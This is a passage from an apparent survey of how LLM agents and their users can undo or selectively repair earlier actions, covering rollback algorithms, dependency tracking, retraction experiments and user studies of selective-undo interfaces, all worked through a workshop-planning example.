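Zhai and colleagues describe an agent's state at time *t* as a pair, (E_t, W_t). E_t, the epistemic state, is the context and everything the agent has learned. W_t is the state of the world, including files, bookings and sent messages. They claim that software can always roll E_t back by truncating the context. How far it can roll W_t back depends on whether the agent's actions were read-only, reversible, compensable or irreversible.

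The paper's main result concerns a user who changes the request while the agent is working. An earlier action that conflicts with the new request adds no burden if it only read something, and usually little if it is reversible. If it is compensable, no method can avoid the burden of compensating for it. If it is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new request. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it means in practice that better tools can reduce the burden and a better model can't.

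A second result identifies the cheapest point to return to. If *i* is the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, that point is

k* = i − 1

The proof assumes that going back further never takes less work, and that only compensable and irreversible actions can conflict with the request. Zhai and colleagues built the Revision Absorber, software that applies this rule. It goes through the compensable and irreversible actions in order, asking a model whether each one conflicts with the request. When it finds a conflict, it reverses or compensates that action and all later ones, cuts the context at k*, and lets the agent plan again.

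The tests used three simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event. The main test had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, and a separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new request | Quality | Steps discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None needed, as the agent had the request from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Compensate for everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
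| Revision Absorber | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Add the request to the context and carry on | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore the request | 1.99 | 0 |

The Absorber did about as well as a restart and discarded far fewer steps. But in those tests the new request always arrived right after the first compensable or irreversible action, so there was almost no later work to discard. Zhai and colleagues tested later requests only with a scripted stand-in for the model. When the request came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the Absorber discarded an average of 2.1 steps, compared with 7.67 for a restart.

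The Absorber's gain over adding the request to the context is also doubtful. Across four settings that differed in how many of the tools were reversible, it scored higher in only one. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 2.07, about the same as ignoring the request (2.08), while a restart scored 2.48.

### What cutting the context removes

The claim about E_t is true in the narrow sense that software can always shorten a text. But cutting the context is linear undo, so it also removes what the agent learned in later good steps. Zhai and colleagues answer that the model can redo its reasoning from the remaining text. That may be true of reasoning, but the agent has to look up outside facts again, and it may not know there is anything to look up. For example, if the context ends before step 4, the agent has neither the venue's confirmation nor any sign that 12 people have received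 an email.

The assumption about conflicts also fails in the workshop example. Step 2 is reversible, so the Absorber would not check it and would find the first conflict at the booking. It would cancel the room, delete the agenda, send a correction, and undo the budget formula and the new file name. It would then remove everything after step 3 from the context. Of the three independent steps, only the dietary column would remain. Both B1 and the context would still contain 14 May. The agent might notice that this contradicts the user's new request and correct the cell, but the algorithm doesn't require it to.

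### Four things a tool can restore

Several coding tools let the user restore the files, the conversation, or both. AgentRewind restores both and adds a note about what went wrong.

| What the software restores | When it suits | What can go wrong in the workshop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | The agent learned useful things but made bad edits | The context describes a dietary column and an agenda that no longer exist |
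| Conversation only | The files are right, but the agent has picked up a wrong idea | The agent finds an agenda that it has no record of writing |
| Both | Nothing from the abandoned attempt is worth keeping | The agent enters 14 May again, or books a second room |
| Both, with a note | The failed attempt taught the agent something | The note is wrong, and stays in place after every later rollback |

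In *Cursor CLI*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, a user argues for restoring the conversation because a bad turn causes "context poisoning". The agent bases later work on broken assumptions even after the user has deleted the bad files. The user's only remedy was to reset the project and start a new session, which also destroyed useful context.

The experiments with AgentRewind support keeping a note, since an agent that went back without one did worse than an agent that never went back.

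### What should survive a rollback

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, work out what such a note should contain. Their software saves a checkpoint before every action. A reviewer, which is the same model with a different prompt, examines the run when the agent asks to go back, and otherwise every four to eight steps. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, a selector looks for the latest checkpoint that avoids the cause of the failure. A memory outside the checkpoints carries over four things:

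- the objective of the task
- what the agent has learned about how its surroundings work
- what earlier attempts achieved
- why the latest attempt failed.

None of these describes the current state, which the agent must get from the restored checkpoint. The prompt includes the rule "Never claim the present" because the rollback may have removed something an earlier attempt achieved. Another rule requires every failure to be listed with the conditions under which it occurred, since a bare "X does not work" would stop the agent from trying X in any situation.

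Yu and colleagues tested the system on text-based simulations of household tasks and science experiments, and on questions that need web searches and other tools. They compared it with five other methods, including GA-Rollback, which restores earlier states, and an agent with no recovery. With DeepSeek-V3, the system's average success rate was 69.43%, while the agent with no recovery averaged 62.86% and GA-Rollback 47.72%. With the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the system averaged 76.54% and the best alternative 73.50%.

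The next table shows success rates on the science tasks with parts of the system switched off.

| Version | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No recovery | 31.37% | 67.89% | 70.11% |
| Notes without rollback | 33.95% | 70.48% | 75.64% |
| Rollback without notes | 35.42% | 69.37% | 74.17% |
| Both | 36.67% | 76.75% | 79.70% |

With DeepSeek-V3, each part helped only a little by itself, and most of the gain came from using them together.

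In one failed run, no rollback could remove a false lesson from the agent's memory, because the memory was outside the checkpoints. The agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It first picked up a hand towel, and because it could hold only one thing, every attempt to pick up something else returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer didn't realise that the agent's hand was full, so the memory ended up with the false lesson that the cloth couldn't be picked up. The fourth rollback went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, but the agent picked up the towel again, and the false lesson still discouraged it from trying the cloth. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

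The rule against describing the present also needs an exception for the workshop. After a restore, the note should record the agenda as something an earlier attempt wrote, but the booking still stands and the 12 people still have the email. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that restoring a checkpoint cannot retract a sent email, but their memory has no section for effects that outlast the rollback. The workshop note would need one, and software could fill it from a record that a restore doesn't rewind, such as the one Zheng and colleagues propose. Restoring a checkpoint also discards every action after it, so the agent would have to redo the good ones.

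### Retracting a claim and whatever rested on it

Researchers in the 1970s worked on a more selective approach, in which a program records why it believes each thing. Stallman and Sussman used such records in a program for analysing circuits in 1977, and Doyle described a general truth-maintenance system in 1979. Each claim in Doyle's system has one or more justifications, and each justification is a list of other claims. According to *Toward a Compositional Knowledge Architecture for a Shared Organizational Cortex* (2026), which adapts the system to an organisation's shared knowledge, a claim has support if

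at least one of its justifications contains only claims that have support themselves.

When a claim loses its support, the system follows the links and relabels whatever rested on it. Suppose the agent has concluded that the workshop is on a Friday because 14 May is a Friday. Withdrawing 14 May removes that justification. But the user asked for 21 May, which is also a Friday, so the conclusion has a second justification and stays. (This rule is stricter than the check that Wang and colleagues used when repairing stored memories.)

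*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) builds on both of these early systems. Its software works with an agent that researches a question on the web and writes a report. The software keeps a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans, draft passages and commitments, which are conclusions the agent has decided to build on.

The software first tries to prevent bad commitments. With a model's help, it estimates how far a commitment would narrow the competing hypotheses (κ), how much contrary evidence it would leave out (λ) and how much work it would take to reverse (γ), each from 0 to 1. TC is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake. The agent may commit only if

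(κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC) ≤ 0.35

If reliable new evidence contradicts a commitment and the software's confidence in the claim falls below 0.5, the software retracts the commitment and any justification that served only that commitment. It marks dependent plans and drafts as stale and keeps whatever has independent support. This takes no model calls, and the old entries stay in the graph with a new label. In one example, the agent considers committing to renewable energy with storage as the best route to net-zero electricity grids. If it had committed and new evidence had then led to a retraction, the software would retract the conclusion, mark the paragraph based on it as stale, and keep the cost data and the rival hypothesis, which includes nuclear power.

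Abaskohi and colleagues compared the system with Open Deep Research, the agent it extends, on two sets of 100 tasks with four models. On average, the system's reports contained 3.6 percentage points more of the findings in the reference answers. With GPT-4o, later evidence overturned 13.1% of the system's commitments, compared with 31.7% for Open Deep Research.

The check before committing accounted for more of this gain than retraction did. On one of the two sets, GPT-4o's reports contained 16.2% of the reference findings with neither part, 17.8% with retraction alone, 19.0% with the check alone, and 19.6% with both. The tests didn't measure whether the software retracted the right claims. Abaskohi and colleagues did find that a stale passage could stay in place when the graph lacked a link, just as a missing link would leave the wrong date in the workshop agenda.

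Some links are likely to be missing because a language model, unlike Doyle's program, doesn't record its reasons. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) argues that rerunning the model can't recover them, so software has to store them as the work happens. *TRACE* (2026) instead uses a model to judge which earlier statements a later one invalidates, but the model may miss some implicit links.

### Losing one fact and keeping the rest

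A selective undo of step 2 should leave the agent with nearly everything it knew.

| In the context before the undo | What the agent needs afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| The workshop is on 14 May | The workshop is on 21 May |
| B1 contains 14 May | B1 is empty |
| The sheet has a dietary column | The same |
| The budget has a corrected formula and a new name | The same |
| The venue has confirmed a room for 14 May | The same, marked for cancellation |
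| The agenda heading reads 14 May | The same, marked for correction |
| 12 people have an email with 14 May | The same, marked for correction |

Five of the seven entries mention 14 May, but three of those are still true, so deleting every mention of the date would remove facts the agent needs for the repair. *PACMI* (2026), on agents' long-term memories, makes the similar point that an outdated record is still the correct answer to a question about the past. Deleting only the call in step 2 would not be enough, because the date also appears in later entries. The selective replay that Yao and colleagues propose would remove too much, because the model has to produce the later steps again.

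The simplest alternative is to leave the context alone and add a message withdrawing the fact. Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how models react to such a message in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one version, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority until a message withdraws it. B is still the right answer because it has the highest score, but in other versions the answer should change.

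All ten models chose correctly before a piece of evidence was withdrawn. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. They tended to drop a conclusion when they lost one reason for it, even when the remaining evidence still supported it. Writing a short line of reasoning before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Across this task and three others, telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on cases where the answer should stay the same by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Further training on each task raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, but little of the gain from training on the simplest task carried over to the others.

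The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But a message that only withdraws 14 May could lead the agent to treat the dietary column or the budget formula as unreliable too. A safer message would give the new date and list the steps that still apply, though Park and colleagues didn't test one.

Software can also use a record of current claims to rebuild what the model reads. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to convert each message in a conversation into updates to a dependency map. Ordinary code then finds everything that depended on a withdrawn claim, and the model that answers questions receives the relevant claims that still stand. The paper proves that the code finds exactly the dependents recorded in the map, but the code will miss a dependent if the map lacks the link to it.

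One test had 930 logic problems, each with seven successive changes to the facts. GPT-4o answered correctly after all seven changes in 34.8% of the problems with the map, 24.2% with ordinary text retrieval and 16.1% with the full text. In another test, 35–40% of the facts were later replaced. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 97.5% of the simple questions correctly with the map and 46.3% with retrieval. The benchmarks supplied the updates in these tests in structured form, but results changed little in the cases where He and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them from raw text instead. The map's advantage was much smaller in long, open-ended conversations. On questions where somebody had later revised a premise, the average score was 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval, on a scale from 0 to 1.

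None of these three groups tested an agent that had reversed one tool call and kept the later ones. To handle that case, the map would need separate entries for what the agent did and what it believed. Undoing step 2 should remove "The workshop is on 14 May", which depends on that step, but keep "12 people have an email with 14 May", which depends on the email tool's result. If the model that builds the map linked the second entry to the first, withdrawing the date would remove both, and the agent might not send a correction because it would have no record of the email.

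## Whether people can choose the step and predict the result

Even if software finds every dependent step and corrects the agent's memory, a person still has to identify the wrong step and decide whether to accept the repair. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from code editors and painting programs, where people undid their own work.

### How often people need selective undo

Yoon and Myers (2014), in *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, measured how often programmers return code to an earlier state. They analysed 1,460 hours of detailed editing logs from 21 people and found 15,095 cases, or 10.3 an hour. The cases ranged in size from a single character to thousands. Of these, 9.5% were selective, meaning the editor's ordinary undo command could not have done them.

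That is about one selective case per hour of logs. The problem can look small because ordinary undo could have handled more than nine cases in ten. Programmers did 34% of their backtracking by deleting or retyping code by hand. Even if that 34% included every selective case, about a quarter of all backtracking was manual work that ordinary undo could have done. Some people would probably keep retyping even if their editor had a selective undo command, just as the workshop user could type over cell B1.

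However, the logs contain only the backtracking that people did, so the 9.5% leaves out cases where a programmer wanted an old version back but gave up because recovering it was too tedious. Programmers also see every edit as they make it and can often undo a mistake before building on it. An agent's user may not look until 40 steps later, when good work is more likely to have followed the mistake. The selective share could therefore be much higher for agents.

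People who use painting software have the same problem. For *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications*, Myers, Lai and colleagues (2015) interviewed nine regular Photoshop users and gave them tasks from an imaginary indecisive boss, who asked for a change, then for other work, and then for the first change to be undone. None of Photoshop's undo commands could undo only the first change. Participants put anything they expected the boss to change on its own layer, which they could hide later. Otherwise, they usually started over.

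Six of the nine participants said selective undo would be useful frequently or almost every day. The other three thought they might not need it because they already used layers or saved copies. But layers only help people who can foresee what they will want to change, and participants also drew on the wrong layer or merged layers too early. An agent's user has even less chance to plan ahead because the agent chooses the steps.

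### Finding the step from its result

*Supporting Selective Undo in a Code Editor* (Yoon and Myers, 2015) presents Azurite, an add-on for the code editor Eclipse that uses the inverse model. A programmer's history soon contains thousands of small edits, so much of the design is meant to help programmers find the right ones. *Visualization of fine-grained code change history* (Yoon, Koo and Myers, 2013) describes a timeline of edits that programmers can filter and search. They can also pick a piece of code and drag a marker along the timeline to see what it looked like at any earlier moment. They can then select several edits and undo them together.

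Similarly, most of the Photoshop users wanted to select an area of the picture and see which operations had contributed to it. Few saw any need to search the history by command name, for example to find the last use of the brush.

Searching from the result is even more useful with an agent, because the user sees the result but didn't perform the steps. The workshop user might first notice the wrong date in the agenda heading, which the agent wrote at step 6. If they undo step 6, the agenda disappears, but B1, the booking and the email still have the wrong date. To find the original mistake, they need to click the heading, see which step wrote it, and trace the date back to step 2.

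This trace follows the same links as the search for dependent steps, but backward, and a missing link also stops it. If the agent took the date from its context, the trace ends at step 6. The software could then suggest earlier steps that contain "14 May" and let the user choose.

### What people expect when they remove a step

Myers and colleagues also asked the nine Photoshop users what selective undo should do. In one example, somebody paints a star and then makes copies of it. All nine thought undoing the creation of the first star should leave the copies in place, as the inverse model would. The researchers then added a step that changed the first star's colour before the copying. All but one participant expected that undoing the colour change would change the copies too, as the script model would. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that their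 preference would depend on the situation.

No single undo model produces both answers, but both make sense if people want to keep the later objects and correct whatever those objects inherited from the mistake. By the same reasoning, the workshop user would want to keep the agenda and change its date.

After the interviews, Myers and colleagues built a painting program called Aquamarine. It uses the script model because many painting operations have no simple inverse. Suppose a user paints a T-shirt, fills it with a new colour, and later adds long sleeves. A second fill can't restore the old colour, because it may spread into the sleeves or miss parts of the shirt that the user has since painted over. Aquamarine avoids this by rerunning the later operations without the first fill.

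In a test of Aquamarine, eight people, four of them professional graphic artists, each tried two versions of the history list. In one version, every operation had a checkbox, and clearing it removed the operation from the picture. In the other, each selective undo appeared as a new entry at the end of the list. All eight strongly preferred the checkboxes, whichever version they saw first. They found the extra undo entries confusing and expected them to clutter the history.

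All eight participants understood the checkboxes, but one result surprised them all. If the user removed the painted T-shirt and kept the fill, the program ran the fill again from the same point. That point was now part of the background, so the colour usually covered all of it, which nobody wanted. Some participants thought the fill should keep its original shape, but most wanted the program to undo the fill along with the shirt.

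Undoing one of an agent's steps can likewise change what its later recorded commands do when they are rerun. Suppose a later step had removed all the empty columns from the attendee sheet. If the date entered in step 2 were the only content in column B, rerunning that command without step 2 would delete the column.

Copy and paste also surprised all but one participant, although Aquamarine treats the clipboard as ordinary programs do. A pasted piece of the picture stays as it was when the user copied it, even if the user later undoes the original. The date in the workshop agenda is much like a pasted copy, so some users would probably expect undoing step 2 to change the heading, and might not check it.

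### Warnings about conflicts

Myers and colleagues first planned to handle conflicts with a dialog box, as Azurite does. The user would choose to cancel the undo, undo the conflicting operations as well, or rerun them on whatever remained. They gave up this plan because finding the exact conflicts took too much computation and produced too many false alarms.

Aquamarine instead highlights later operations in orange if they overlap the area that the undo will change. It doesn't highlight new shapes or whole-picture effects, because highlighting every overlap would mark too much of the list. Participants agreed that this was a reasonable way to find conflicts and fix them by hand.

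These studies were informal. Most of the eight participants drew random lines and shapes, and nobody counted how many of their predictions were right. The results show that people can understand a checkbox in a short history of their own work, but the workshop user has to do more than that.

Myers and colleagues also cite the 2006 study by Cass, Fernandes and Polidore as evidence that people could predict and understand the effects of selective undo in systems that model dependencies. This is encouraging for cascading undo, but the dependencies in such systems are often visible or familiar. A programmer knows that a method can't exist without its class, but the workshop user doesn't know where the agent found the date for the agenda.

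A checkbox would also be misleading beside some of an agent's steps. Clearing a box beside "Emailed 12 people" can't remove the email from anyone's inbox, the way clearing one in a painting program removes a brush stroke. The interface could instead offer a button that drafts a correction.

### When an agent did the work

There seems to be no user study of selective undo on an agent's log. The nearest evidence comes from two tools, one that lets people go back and edit an agent's work and another that helps them understand a long agent run.

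*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for developers who work with teams of agents. The agents communicate by message, and AGDebugger saves a checkpoint before they process each one. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue on a new branch. The old branch stays visible, but the new one doesn't keep any of the work that originally followed the edited message.

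In the first part of the study, six people who already knew the right answers looked for the errors in two failed runs. One log had 71 messages and about 6,400 words, and the other had 90 messages and about 7,200 words. Participants had 15 minutes for each run, and with AGDebugger they spent about ten of those minutes reading before their first edit. Reading either log in full would take nearly half an hour at an ordinary speed, so they must have skimmed. They described the errors equally well with AGDebugger and with a simpler version that couldn't go back, but five of the six preferred AGDebugger.

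In the second part, eight other people received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to the right answer. They made 24 edits, of which 14 gave the agents more specific instructions. Only two people succeeded, and both had edited messages near the beginning of the run. Participants still liked being able to go back, rating the feature 4.9 out of 5 on average.

The success rate was low partly because the agents were much weaker than current ones. But Epperson and colleagues also report that participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, which better agents won't necessarily solve. The agents sometimes seemed to ignore the change, its effect could take several messages to appear, and a different result might have been due to chance. One participant resorted to writing an instruction in capital letters.

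All 14 participants had experience with language models, and the tasks were questions with one correct answer. A workshop organiser may find a log of tool calls harder to read than they did, but would only need to recognise a wrong date, not work out why a team of agents failed.

### Making a long run readable

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied people who return to an agent's work after it has run for hours. They first interviewed 12 researchers and engineers who used agents nearly every day. All 12 had trouble working out what the agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another caught a faulty line of code that invalidated an entire experiment, but only because they knew the subject well enough to find the result suspicious.

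Their tool, Atlas, shows a run as a tree, with the user's goal at the root and a node for each of the agent's turns. Branches show the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Clicking on a node shows what the agent did and why, and which documents or results belong to that turn. Users can also follow a link from a document back to the turn that produced it, as the workshop user needs to do with the agenda.

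Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs based on their own research questions, using Atlas for one and an ordinary chat window with a document viewer for the other. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 documents and other results. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary tools. The median workload score, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary tools.

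The ordinary chat log contained the same postponed and ruled-out directions as the tree, but participants often failed to find them. An undo tool therefore has to record more information about each step and also present it so that people can find the step they want.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether participants found more mistakes or made better decisions. However, one case from a later week of free use, with six participants, suggests that the tree can correct a false impression. A participant believed from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to obtain the intended data.

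The tree also had drawbacks. Three of the 14 participants found it easier to keep their place in the ordinary tools, although two of them said they were still learning Atlas. During the week of free use, most people stayed in the chat window and didn't discover the other views on their own. In the earlier painting studies, no participant had used or heard of Photoshop's optional non-linear history, which was off by default. A selective undo command that users have to look for could easily go unused, so it would help to offer it in the chat when the user reports a mistake.

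Atlas users can't edit the agent's history from the tree, though several wanted to reopen a branch or revise a decision. One explained that to steer the agent, "I need to know what point to steer". Suh and colleagues leave an editable tree to future work.

### Grouping steps without hiding the wrong one

Aquamarine's users mainly asked for a way to group operations so that they could undo several at once. Agent users need groups even more, because few people want to read 40 separate tool calls. But the groups that make a log easier to read may not be the right ones to undo.

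Software could group logged actions automatically. *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020), a paper on separating mixed code changes, describes earlier work by Dias and colleagues, who tested 13 measures for deciding which small edits belong together. The useful measures included the time between two edits, the number of log entries between them, and whether they changed the same class.

These measures would work badly for undoing step 2. The dietary column comes right after the wrong date and is in the same file, so the software would probably group the two. The email comes five steps later, in a different program, so the software would probably put it in another group. The table compares three ways to group the workshop steps.

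| Basis for the groups | Steps grouped with step 2 | Good later work at risk if the user undoes the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's prompt | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Dietary column, budget formula and budget file name |
| The file that the step changed | 1 and 3 | Dietary column |
| Use of the wrong date | 4, 6 and 7 | None |

Grouping by file still helps people read the log, because they know what an attendee sheet and a budget are. The user could browse the log by file and then, after choosing step 2, switch to a view of the steps that used its date. An Atlas node has a limitation similar to that of the prompt group in the table. One turn can contain several tool calls, so undoing a whole node could remove good steps along with the bad one.

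The log should also show who made each change, because the user and the agent may edit the same files. In *Just Undo It* (Rasch, Perzl and colleagues, 2024), 32 people worked in pairs, stacking blocks in virtual reality. The study compared undo for one selected object, for a person's own actions, and for everybody's actions in order. The last kind made people feel more connected to their partner, but partners also disturbed each other more. When one partner is an agent, this disturbance matters only for the user, who would mind if a command meant to undo the agent's steps removed the 21 May they had just typed into B1.

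### What to show before the user confirms

A preview can tell the user what will happen without expecting them to work it out from the log. Suppose the user has chosen step 2 and entered 21 May as the right date. The log shows that the booking tool read B1 and that the email tool read the booking, but the agent typed the agenda's date from its context. A useful preview might look like this:

| Item | Now | After the repair | Link to step 2 |
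| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email to 12 people | Gives 14 May and the old room | A second email gives 21 May and the new room | Recorded, through the booking |
| Room | Booked for 14 May | Booked for 21 May, with the old booking cancelled and the fee still unknown | Recorded |
| Cell B1 | 14 May | 21 May | The chosen step |
| Agenda heading | 14 May | 21 May | A guess, because the date matches |
| Dietary column | In the sheet | No change | None found |
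| Budget formula | Corrected | No change | None found |
| Budget file | Has its new name | No change | None found |

The email and the booking come first because they are the hardest to correct if the repair goes wrong. People may not read to the end of a long preview. Of the 14 researchers in the Atlas study, 13 said they usually skimmed an agent's output and focused on what looked important. The preview should also include the full text of the second email, since the user can't edit it after it is sent.

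The preview should also show the items that won't change, so the user can spot a missing link. Suppose the agenda heading read "the second Friday in May" and the software didn't recognise this as 14 May. A list of affected steps would leave the agenda out, but a preview that showed the heading beside the words "No change" would let the user see the mistake. For a 40-step run, the software could group these items by file, as long as the user can open each group and read it. "None found" is also more accurate than "independent", because the log may not contain every link.

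For local files, the software can make the repair on a branch and show the actual result. This would have revealed the spreading fill in Aquamarine before it changed the picture. When the user confirms, the software should apply the version they saw. If it asked the model to write the agenda again, the new text might differ from the one they approved.

A preview of an outside action is less certain. The software can show the request it will send to the venue but not the reply, and somebody else may take the room while the user is reading. If the venue has no room on 21 May, the software should stop before cancelling the old booking and tell the user.

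Checkboxes suit this kind of preview because a ticked box means "make this correction" and doesn't suggest that the software can erase an email. The user could clear the box beside the agenda if the software had guessed wrongly, or correct the local files now and leave the booking until later. They should not be able to send the second email naming a new room before the venue has confirmed it.

After the repair, the same table can show what happened, including the venue's confirmation and any difference from the preview. AGDebugger's users had no easy way to check whether an edit had worked, but the workshop user could compare each result with what they approved. For a small mistake that nothing else used, such as a misspelt column heading, a single line with the old and new spelling would be enough.
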